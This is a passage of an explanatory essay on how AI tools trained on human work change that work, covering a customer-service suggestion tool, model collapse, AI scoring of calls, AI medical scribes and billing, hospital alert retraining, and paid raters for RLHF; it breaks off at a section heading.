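Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

An outside AI company built the tool on a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model. The company trained the model further on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. It also marked the conversations of agents whom the software firm considered top performers. It then trained the model to favour replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

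This meant the tool could pick up tacit knowledge. The best agents, for example, often ask more questions before they diagnose a problem, which takes longer at first but means they waste less time solving the wrong one. A model can learn this from the difference between successful and unsuccessful chats, so nobody had to write it down as a rule. The tool shows agents suggested replies, which they can send, edit or ignore, along with links to documents. It makes no suggestion when it has too few examples of a situation.

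Most of the agents who got the tool received it in the autumn and winter of 2020, after a small pilot that August. Each had to attend a three-hour online session first, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team often started months apart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results with the results of agents who did not yet have it, allowing for the time of year and experience.

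Managers decided who got access first, which could bias the comparison. So the economists repeated the comparison using the date when anyone in an agent's team first got access, and found a similar effect on chat speed. The pilot, whose users were chosen at random, also gave similar results, but it adds little evidence because it had only 22 identifiable users and the list of control-group agents was missing.

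### Large gains for new agents and none for the best

With the tool, agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour, an increase of 15% on their earlier average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Less experienced agents also improved more than experienced ones. Agents who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

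The best agents began to solve a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers became a little less satisfied. Some of this decline could be chance, since people picked out for an unusually good few months tend to do less well afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in the number of problems solved per hour and did not find it, but that check doesn't cover the share of problems solved or customer satisfaction.

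A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, makes chance a less likely explanation. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents randomly given an AI assistant with agents who were not, so any natural decline after a good spell should have affected both groups. Among the top fifth of agents, the assistant lowered customers' ratings and increased the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Across all agents, ratings rose, but the share who came back did not detectably change.

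Alibaba's customers also wrote shorter and simpler messages when agents used the assistant, sent fewer pictures, and more often replied with brief agreement. A later model trained on these chats would have less of the customer's own account of the problem to learn from, even where the agent had ignored every suggestion.

### Copied wording and learned skill

An agent's chats can look more like those of the best agents because the agent pastes in suggested wording, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", or because the agent has learned something about diagnosis from repeated suggestions, such as to ask which version of the software a customer uses. If the tool were removed, the agent might still ask about the version but would no longer have the phrase to paste.

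The tool sometimes went down for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, once because an engineer's test crashed it. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month handled chats barely faster than they had before they got it. After three months, they were clearly faster than before, even without suggestions. This gain appeared among agents who had followed the tool closely from the beginning, but not among those who had mostly ignored it.

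That is fairly good evidence of a lasting, useful change. If experience alone explained the agents' faster chats, the ones who ignored the tool should have sped up too. But outages were rare and may have come at unusual times, and the two groups of agents may have differed in other ways, such as their willingness to learn. The economists also knew how long these chats took but not whether each one solved the problem. An agent who had memorised stock replies would be faster in an outage without being any better at diagnosis.

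Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the text of the chats, which is a rougher measure. They represented each conversation's meaning as a list of numbers and scored the similarity between lists from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Before the tool, the average similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' chats was 0.55. Among agents who had the tool, it rose to 0.61. The rise is larger than it looks, because even the same agent's chats from different months had a similarity of only 0.67. Less skilled agents changed their language more than top performers did, so the two groups converged mostly because the less skilled agents began to write more like the better ones.

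The economists call this evidence only suggestive, since customers' questions may also have changed. The measure also can't separate phrasing from method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two in code that people submitted to contests, by comparing the text of the entries separately from their apparent approach. It concludes that common AI tools may standardise how people express a solution without necessarily narrowing the strategies they try. However, contests reward people for being different, which call centres mostly don't do.

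Convergence can improve the record of agents' chats. If a new agent now asks the questions a good agent would ask, her chats are better examples for the next model than they would have been without the tool. But the record may also lose good methods that only a few people used.

### Which parts of the loop anyone has seen

The full loop has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence at the software firm |
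|---|---|
| Top agents' chats train the tool | Documented |
| Agents adopt its suggestions | Measured, at 38% of suggestions on average |
| Agents' chats become more alike | Measured, but the cause is uncertain |
| The mixed chats train later versions | Reported in outline, without the share of suggested text |
| Top agents devise fewer new solutions | Inferred |
| Later versions get worse | Looked for and not found |

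According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the AI company kept using top agents' conversations for training and updated the model during the study. Later versions therefore probably learned from some messages that earlier versions had suggested, unless the company filtered them out. The tool is thus one of the few workplace systems that have very likely learned from behaviour they had changed.

The economists looked for a decline by comparing agents who got the tool early with those who got it later and so started on a newer version. Both groups gained about the same amount in their first month. This is reassuring only for the short period studied. The comparison also would not detect a loss of variety that had not yet made agents slower.

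*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that no one has yet studied the full loop, in which AI systems make people's writing more uniform and are then trained on that writing.

### Why the best agents may stop finding new solutions

The software firm paid its agents an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, mostly for chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay. Agents earned nothing extra when the tool suggested their methods to colleagues.

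This could matter more once the tool is in place. Suppose agents usually handle a certain payroll fault with a slow method. A skilled agent could work out a better one, but it would take her an hour, and she expects to see the fault eight times.

Without the tool, the new method would save her ten minutes each time, or 80 minutes in total, so spending the hour is worthwhile. Suppose the tool suggests a passable shortcut that saves five of those ten minutes. Her method would then save only another 40 minutes, which is less than the hour, so she accepts the shortcut. If 1,000 colleagues each met the fault eight times, her method would have saved them another 40,000 minutes, or about 670 hours, but none of that counts towards her bonus.

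The agent's own method is missing from the record because she never developed it, not because she is withholding expertise to protect her bargaining position. Reweighting the record can't recover it, just as it can't recover the methods that the phone-factory workers had no chance to try.

Top agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although this gained them little speed and slightly lowered the quality of their chats. That fits the theory, but nobody counted new solutions. Ni and colleagues found signs of a different cause at Alibaba, where agents handle several chats at once. When top agents there used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. If this is the cause, the tool interrupted a good routine, and paying people for new ideas would not help.

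Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to reward workers for what they contribute to the tool's training. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the tool's suggestions and write better ones. A bonus based only on speed might discourage those contributions, particularly because managers commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, much as workers in Roy's machine shop expected managers to cut piece rates.

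### How far variety could fall

A simple calculation shows how much the record's variety depends on whether agents change the way they write when the tool isn't helping. Variety here is the number of messages, out of 100, that agents wrote in their own way and not in the tool's house style. It starts at 100, and the tool then replaces 40% of the messages, chosen at random, with text in the house style.

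If agents' unaided messages stay as varied as they were at the start, the record's variety drops to 60 and stays there however often the company retrains the tool. But agents may come to write like the record they work with. In the second round, only 60% of their unaided messages would then be in their own style, and the tool would replace 40% of those, leaving 0.6 × 60 = 36. A third round would leave 0.6 × 36 = 21.6. The table also includes a middle case, in which the variety of unaided messages is halfway between its original level and that of the previous round's record.

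| Round | Unaided style stays the same | Unaided style moves halfway | Unaided style follows the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 44.4 | 21.6 |
| Long run | 60 | 42.9 | 0 |

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) proves similar results for a more general model, in which each writer's style is a set of probabilities over features such as word choice. If all writers adapt towards the same style, the differences between them shrink exponentially. If each also keeps some attachment to a preferred style, the differences settle above zero. The paper also finds that when everyone conforms to the same degree, retraining a shared language model on people's writing changes the style they drift towards but not how far apart they end up. Variety in the paper's model depends most on how attached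 people are to their own style.

The 40% in the example is probably too high for the software firm. Agents there adopted 38% of the suggestions they received, but the tool made none in 30 to 40% of chats. Real suggestions also vary with the conversation. The calculation is more useful for showing what a company would need to measure. To see whether agents' unaided style had changed, a company could compare the wording of chats during outages with that of chats from before it introduced the tool. The published results for outages cover the length of chats but not their wording.

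Before training its next model, a company that logs its suggestions can remove the ones agents accepted unchanged. This would restore the original variety among the remaining messages in the first column, but not in the last, because there the agents' own messages have changed too.

### Model collapse and the value of old data

The last column resembles model collapse, a decline that can occur when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model first loses rare cases, and later models converge on something that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variety.

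Rare cases disappear first because samples are finite. If something occurs in one of every 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A model trained on a sample that misses it may never produce it, and a later model trained only on that model's output then cannot recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Later versions trained without any of the original text became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. This second test also used twice as many passes through the data, which may explain part of the difference.

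Developers can keep their old data and add to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models avoid collapse when synthetic data are added to real data instead of replacing them. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, this can hold even as the real share of the data approaches zero, though it also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse very quickly. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, finds that the harm generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share approaches zero.

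Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while others disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on developers throwing away their old data, which is unrealistic, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Even developers who keep their old data may be able to train on only a fixed amount. Drawing a fixed-size sample from the accumulated data leads to a slow decline, according to the summary of earlier research in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026).

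There is more reason for optimism about call centres in one respect. Customers will keep bringing rare problems whatever the model has learned, so those problems will stay in the record. Keeping old chats preserves existing methods, but the chats can't contain answers to faults that appeared later, so people still have to work out new methods.

Fresh human data could supply them, and some estimates of how much a model needs are encouragingly low. In a simulation in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), replacing about 5% of each generation's data with new real samples preserved 95% of the original diversity. That figure doesn't carry over to the invented call centre. Suppose 5% of its record comes from agents who never use the tool and never change their style, while everyone else follows the record as in the last column. Variety then settles at

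5 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 12

out of 100. Keeping half of the original variety would take about 29% of the record. The simulation loses variety through chance omissions, which a few fresh samples can repair, but the tool in the example replaces four messages in ten every round.

Such remedies also need people whose behaviour AI has not altered. *The social consequences of AI delegation* questions whether such people still exist, since models may shape what people do before anyone records it as human data. The software firm did have such a group, the agents without the tool, among whom the similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' chats stayed at about 0.55 throughout the study. A company starting in 2026 might have more trouble finding one, because agents can consult their own chatbots.

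### Software that scores every call

In most experiments on model collapse, a model learns directly from its own output. In customer service, agents reject more suggestions than they accept, and a company can choose to train only on chats that went well. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats such filtering as a force separate from random drift. A good filter could improve the record with each round, but this depends heavily on how the company judges whether a chat went well. At Alibaba, a filter based on customers' ratings would have favoured chats written with the assistant, although customers were no less likely to return with the same problem.

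Employers can now use software to assess every conversation. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, records its calls and scores them with an OpenAI system. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that it had been running for only a couple of months, covered dozens of staff, and also helped the company look for ways to increase sales.

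An anonymous employee contrasted this with having a manager listen in occasionally, and complained of "being monitored absolutely every word that you say". The company replied that reviewing every call lets it coach staff better and keep its service consistent. It had received no formal complaints.

Neither Rose nor Tech Times UK reports a comparison of calls before and after the scoring began, so the scoring's effect on what Co-op's agents say is unknown. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that agents will put more effort into whatever earns a pass. Fifty criteria leave them less to neglect than two or three would, which may be good for callers if the criteria are sensible. But an agent who has to satisfy all 50 has less freedom to handle a call in her own way, for example by allowing a long silence when a caller has just lost a parent and may need it more than the next item on the list.

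The effect may be weaker where scores have few consequences. Burger King has been testing a headset assistant that can detect when employees say "please", "thank you" or "welcome" to customers. The company says it uses the results to understand service patterns and coach staff, and that it does not score individuals for using particular phrases.

Anyone who later trains a model on scored calls would find it harder to identify speech altered by the scoring than replies copied from suggestions. A suggestion tool can log what it offered, so a developer can check whether an agent copied it. But a condolence offered to satisfy a scoring criterion looks the same in a transcript as one the agent would have offered anyway. Co-op could still estimate the effect of a new criterion by applying it to a random half of its agents and comparing how often each half does what the criterion rewards.

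## Clinical notes written for billing and for software

It can be hard to tell why a phrase is in a doctor's note, just as it can be hard to tell why someone offered condolences on a scored call. "Denies chest pain" may mean that the doctor asked, that a template supplied the words, or that someone copied them from last month's note. Hospitals train prediction models on these records, and many now use AI to draft the notes too.

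### Whom a clinical note serves

Clinicians read each other's notes to learn what is wrong with a patient and what the plan is. In the United States, insurers also use the notes to decide whether a visit justified its bill, and lawyers may read them if treatment goes wrong. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians in California who had all these readers in mind. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient turned out to have it. A neurosurgeon had to show that a patient had tried a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before the insurer would approve an operation. Another specialist recorded how ill patients were partly so that the hospital's expected death rate, which its actual rate is compared with, would be high enough.

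A model trained on such notes learns these habits along with the medicine. The same phrase, "low suspicion", may be a real estimate of probability or a legally cautious "no".

Notes have also grown longer and more repetitive. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examines 2.7 million notes from a medical centre in Oregon. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the share of text identical to the same author's previous note on the patient rose from 48% to 59%. In 2018, clinicians typed 29% of the text, while 56% came from templates and 15% from copying. Templates save time, but they can insert normal examination findings that nobody checked.

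Billing is a plausible cause of long clinical notes. American doctors bill office visits at levels that reflect the complexity of the visit, and until 2021 the level depended heavily on how much history and examination the note contained. Notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits, after allowing for other factors. But more complex visits should produce longer notes anyway, so the difference doesn't show how much text doctors added for the insurer.

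Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from a Pennsylvania health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. Half of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

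Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author. Copying a fact forward keeps it where the next reader will look, so a ban on copying would leave useful information scattered across hundreds of old notes. Copying also spreads mistakes. A model that counts mentions would treat a diagnosis in 20 notes as strong evidence, even if one doctor made it and 19 others copied it. Deleting the duplicates would correct the count, but it would also remove a sign that later doctors thought the diagnosis worth keeping.

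Redesigned templates are the best-tested remedy for overlong notes. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which a standard template and some teaching led trainee doctors to write shorter, better notes. Two studies of children's wards and clinics had similar results. Shorter notes might make better training data, but nobody appears to have tested that.

### What the hour of a blood test reveals

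Even the parts of a record that aren't prose reflect what doctors do as well as how patients are. In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive about three years later. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they compared two simple models. One used the test's result, and the other used its timing, which included the hour, the weekday, and whether and how recently the patient had had the same test before. Both also included age, sex and race. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved the prediction, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

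Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them, so the time of the test reflects a judgment they may never have written down. By contrast, patients who had a cholesterol test were more likely to survive than those who didn't, whatever the result, because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

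A hospital can use the timing of tests to help predict survival. Where patients had had the same test twice, timing and results together predicted survival better than either alone for 127 of 210 tests. But these predictions can become wrong when the hospital changes its testing schedule. Suppose 100 patients a month have a 4 am test because a doctor is worried, and 15 of them die within three years. The hospital then moves its routine blood tests to 4 am so that the results are ready for the morning round. This adds 400 ordinary patients a month, of whom 20 will die within three years. A model that relies on the hour would predict 75 deaths among the 500 patients instead of 35, even though every entry in the record is correct and no patient's health has changed.

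Agniel and colleagues warn that a model like theirs might work only at the hospitals where they built it, and would need updating even there. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) reports this need for updating in a widely used set of hospital records, where prediction models built on earlier records performed poorly on later ones after the record system changed in 2008.

Billing codes can mislead in a similar way. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Albumin costs more than the alternative, crystalloids, so patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients given crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. Comparing only patients with the code would make albumin look more effective than it is, because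 the crystalloid group is sicker.

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on doctors' decisions to order tests. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports such control analyses. Hospitals can use them to learn whether a model is vulnerable to a change in practice, but not to predict the change.

### How much time AI scribes save

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes or neither. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

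Other studies found savings of different sizes. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, ambient AI scribes cut documentation time by about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a fall of 16 minutes a day, or 10%, in an observational study of five American hospitals. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that documentation time per patient was 28% lower when doctors used a scribe.

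Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Doctors in the first trial used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, those notes took about a third less time (9.5 ÷ 29.5), which is close to the emergency department's figure. The same calculation for DAX gives 5%, so the choice of product may matter too.

Doctors in that trial reported "occasional" clinically significant inaccuracies. Guo and colleagues heard of a scribe that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's, and of others that recorded possible diagnoses as firm ones. Clinicians corrected the errors they noticed, but the ones they missed are now in the record, where colleagues can copy them.

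### Speaking so that the software can hear

An AI scribe can't see where a patient is pointing. In Guo and colleagues' study, 18 of the 30 clinicians described changing how they communicated to help the scribe, for instance by saying aloud that a rash was on the patient's right arm. Some recited standard phrases such as "lungs are clear" during an examination, or summarised the plan problem by problem at the end.

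*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) found the same among 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. When a patient said "it hurts here", one doctor would reply, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee". Many of the doctors thought that explaining what they were doing helped patients understand more. The change may also improve the record, as may happen when people demonstrate a task instead of just doing it.

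The doctors also left things unsaid. One told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only later wrote that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Notes could also omit what doctor and patient already knew. A scribe's note about weight loss and nutrition left out the patient's metastatic cancer because nobody had mentioned it.

Some doctors didn't mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments, and some patients asked them to turn it off. The doctor still writes a note, so the medical record has no gap. But a company that trained a model on the recordings would have too few of the most sensitive conversations. Meta would have a similar gap in its data after its employees used the pause button.

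The scribe may even change the care patients receive. One doctor used to look at a half-typed note, see that it was short, and realise which questions they had not yet asked. They lost that reminder when they stopped typing.

These are interviews with volunteers, so they show that clinicians speak differently but not how much or how often. A clinic could measure this by recording every visit, with consent, and having the software draft notes for a random half. If doctors knew before each visit whether the software would draft the note, comparing the transcripts would separate the effect of speaking for the scribe from the effect of being recorded.

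### Fuller records and inflated bills

Scribes also seem to increase billing. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units (the points Medicare uses to price services) a week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Some of the increase came from 0.8 more visits a week, but the amount billed per visit also rose slightly.

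More billing could mean three different things. Suppose a patient comes in about a sore knee.

- The doctor also adjusts the patient's blood pressure tablets but, typing from memory that evening, would have forgotten to mention it. The scribe includes it, and the record is fuller.
- The patient mentions heartburn in passing, and the scribe lists it as a diagnosis. This inflates the record, even if nobody intended it. One of the Toronto doctors found heartburn listed as the main diagnosis after a remark like this.
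- The doctor asks about the patient's diabetes mainly because discussing it supports a higher bill. The note is accurate, but the visit has changed.

An insurer may see one extra diagnosis whether the coding is accurate or inflated. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell the two apart, and they found no increase in the share of claims that insurers rejected. The lack of an increase is only weak reassurance, because insurers usually check a claim against the note, not the conversation.

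There is decent evidence that some of the increase comes from fuller recording. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a health system representative says doctors often finish notes long after the visit and forget things they could have billed for. Consultant360 reports that diagnostic billing codes became more accurate in the Wisconsin trial. But codes can become more accurate on average even if some visits are newly given diagnoses they shouldn't have.

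Claims data alone can't show whether AI scribes cause higher billing. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that use scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The analysis had no comparison group, and the billing rules changed in 2021. Trilliant Health's earlier figures show level 4 visits in physicians' offices rising by 6.5 points between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase might have happened without scribes.

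People in the industry are less cautious in private, where investors, insurers and providers agree that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity", Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026). Their agreement supports the claim that bills have risen, but not the claim that the bills are wrong. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, concludes that the tools' accuracy may be hard to verify and that their effect on spending is uncertain.

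Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. An audit could distinguish the blood pressure tablets from the heartburn. It could not show that payment prompted the question about diabetes, because the question is on the recording. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare similar visits under different payment rules.

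Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna, without waiting for audits, began lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. This could discourage inflated claims, but it also gives doctors a reason to document even more.

Fuller notes can skew a model's predictions even when the notes are honest. Dai and colleagues cite a cancer practice in Texas where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. If a model trained on the older notes added two percentage points to a patient's risk of serious illness for each diagnosis, its estimates for the same patients would rise by 2.2 points on average.

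### Models trained on notes

Predicting which patients will soon return can help American hospitals avoid financial penalties for high readmission rates and identify patients who may need more help at home. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) describes an early language model that predicted readmission from clinical notes. It advises hospitals to retrain the model on their own records, because notes vary between institutions. In 2023, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York introduced NYUTron, which they trained on millions of the health system's own notes to predict readmissions, deaths, lengths of stay and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

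These models certainly learned from text shaped by templates, copying and billing, because ordinary hospital notes contain all three. How much this harms their predictions is much less clear. Phrases written for the insurer probably help a model predict whether the insurer will refuse to pay, but they may help it predict deaths only as long as doctors keep using them in the same circumstances.

Developers can avoid some of the copied text by choosing which notes to use. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024), which tested a clinical language model at four New York hospitals, used the notes doctors write when they admit a patient, mainly because these are available early. In Steinkamp and colleagues' data, the equivalent notes averaged 798 new words, far more than most other kinds.

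Choosing different notes doesn't help when nobody recorded the relevant facts. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 patients whose readmission a model had failed to predict. Many had returned because of unstable housing or a lack of transport, which even free-text notes rarely mention. The paper also recommends recalibrating the model regularly, and retraining it on recent data when necessary, because coding and documentation styles change. This is sensible when only the documentation has changed, but it can be dangerous if using the model has changed how patients are treated.

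### When a useful alert misleads the next model

Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a year with raised lactate, a warning sign in a blood test. Without prompt treatment, 40% of them deteriorate, compared with 10% of patients who don't have the sign. A model learns this and alerts doctors to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The doctors treat all 200 promptly, and only 8% deteriorate. Each year, the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's records.

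| Year | Risk the model assigns to raised lactate | Alert? | Patients with the sign who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 80 of 200 |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 16 of 200 |
| 3 | 8% | No | 80 of 200 |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 16 of 200 |

In the third year, the model rates patients with raised lactate as slightly safer than everyone else. The alerts stop, doctors go back to treating these patients late, and 64 more of them deteriorate than the year before. The records are accurate throughout, but they show how patients fared with the treatment, and the model has to predict how they would fare without it. Björkegren and colleagues' simulated rule for phone users switched back and forth in the same way.

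*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem mathematically as a case of performative prediction. No published study appears to have followed a hospital's own alert through such a cycle, but models have made the underlying mistake with real records. In the 1990s, models trained on pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care.

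Ordinary checks can make matters worse. In the second year, the model predicts that 40% of the flagged patients will deteriorate and only 8% do, so a routine review would find it inaccurate and recommend retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) points out that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. Conversely, if doctors withhold treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of them will die, and the model will look accurate.

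Keeping the old records helps for a while. If the hospital trained on all its data so far, the model would assign raised lactate a risk of 24% in the third year, the average of 40% and 8%, and the alert would still fire. After another year of successful treatment, the average would fall to about 19% and the alert would stop.

The hospital could also give the model data on who received treatment. This works only if some similar patients went untreated, and here doctors treated everyone. If they had left untreated only the few patients who looked well, the data would make going without treatment seem safer than it is.

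The most reliable solution is to withhold the alert from a random group, but this is much harder to justify in a hospital than in an office or a phone experiment. Withholding it from ten of the 200 patients would lead to about three extra deteriorations a year. With only ten patients, the estimate of the untreated risk could easily fall anywhere between 10% and 70%. Records from before the alert can't be used to test whether it helps, because they contain no information about what the treatment would have changed, as *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains.

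A less troubling option is to randomise alerts only for patients close to the 20% threshold, where doctors are unsure whether treatment is worthwhile. That would show whether the threshold is in the right place, but it would reveal little about patients with a 40% risk. For those patients, a hospital may do better to keep the original estimate and leave them out of the retraining.

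## Paid raters whose judgments train AI models

Doctors write notes to treat patients and bill insurers, and hospitals then use the notes to train models. Paid raters, by contrast, judge AI answers mainly so that developers can evaluate and train AI. This gives developers much more control over the work, because they can tell raters what to look for, check their judgments and dismiss them. That control should make ratings better training data than records of ordinary work, but it also gives raters reasons to record judgments they don't hold.

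### What a rater does

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. Raters pick a task from a dashboard and read a real user's prompt, from which OpenAI has tried to remove personal information. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of answers. According to their guide, an excellent answer reflects the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other contractors may review their work. When a rater prefers one answer to another, that choice can become preference data for a reward model.

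Many raters get their work through brokers such as Mercor and Surge. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows an American content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, which then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. Her next job was to judge chatbot conversations on things like tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Worried that this job would disappear too, she started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

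Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. On 4 December 2026, platforms' typical advertised rates for legal, medical and financial work open to US residents ran from $24 to $300 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. But high rates don't make the work secure, as Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) points out.

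*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found that 160 American data workers earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Only 30% said their employers paid them while they waited for tasks. Someone who earned $15 an hour for 29 hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would make $435 in 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. The survey circulated through workers' networks and social media, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer it.

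Raters may also find it risky to complain. Fortune (2025) reports a complaint alleging that Alphabet's AI workers faced illegal restrictions on discussing pay. A team leader said that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a survey about pay and working conditions. If raters can't easily talk to each other, they may be slower to discover that an instruction confuses everyone.

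### How choices become scores

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a version of it. For two answers to the same prompt, it is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

P is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the two answers' reward scores, and e is about 2.718. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, so only the gap between them matters. Rearranging the formula gives that gap:

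r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 70% of raters prefer A and everyone reports honestly, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If raters split evenly, it is zero.

An even split can mean that raters disagree strongly or that none of them cares, and the formula treats these cases alike. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who are unsure but have to give a rating may record something that isn't a preference. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on such ratings.) The paper also finds that raters often have no real preference about greetings and routine factual answers, so they give a rating just to complete the task.

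### A bonus for matching the majority

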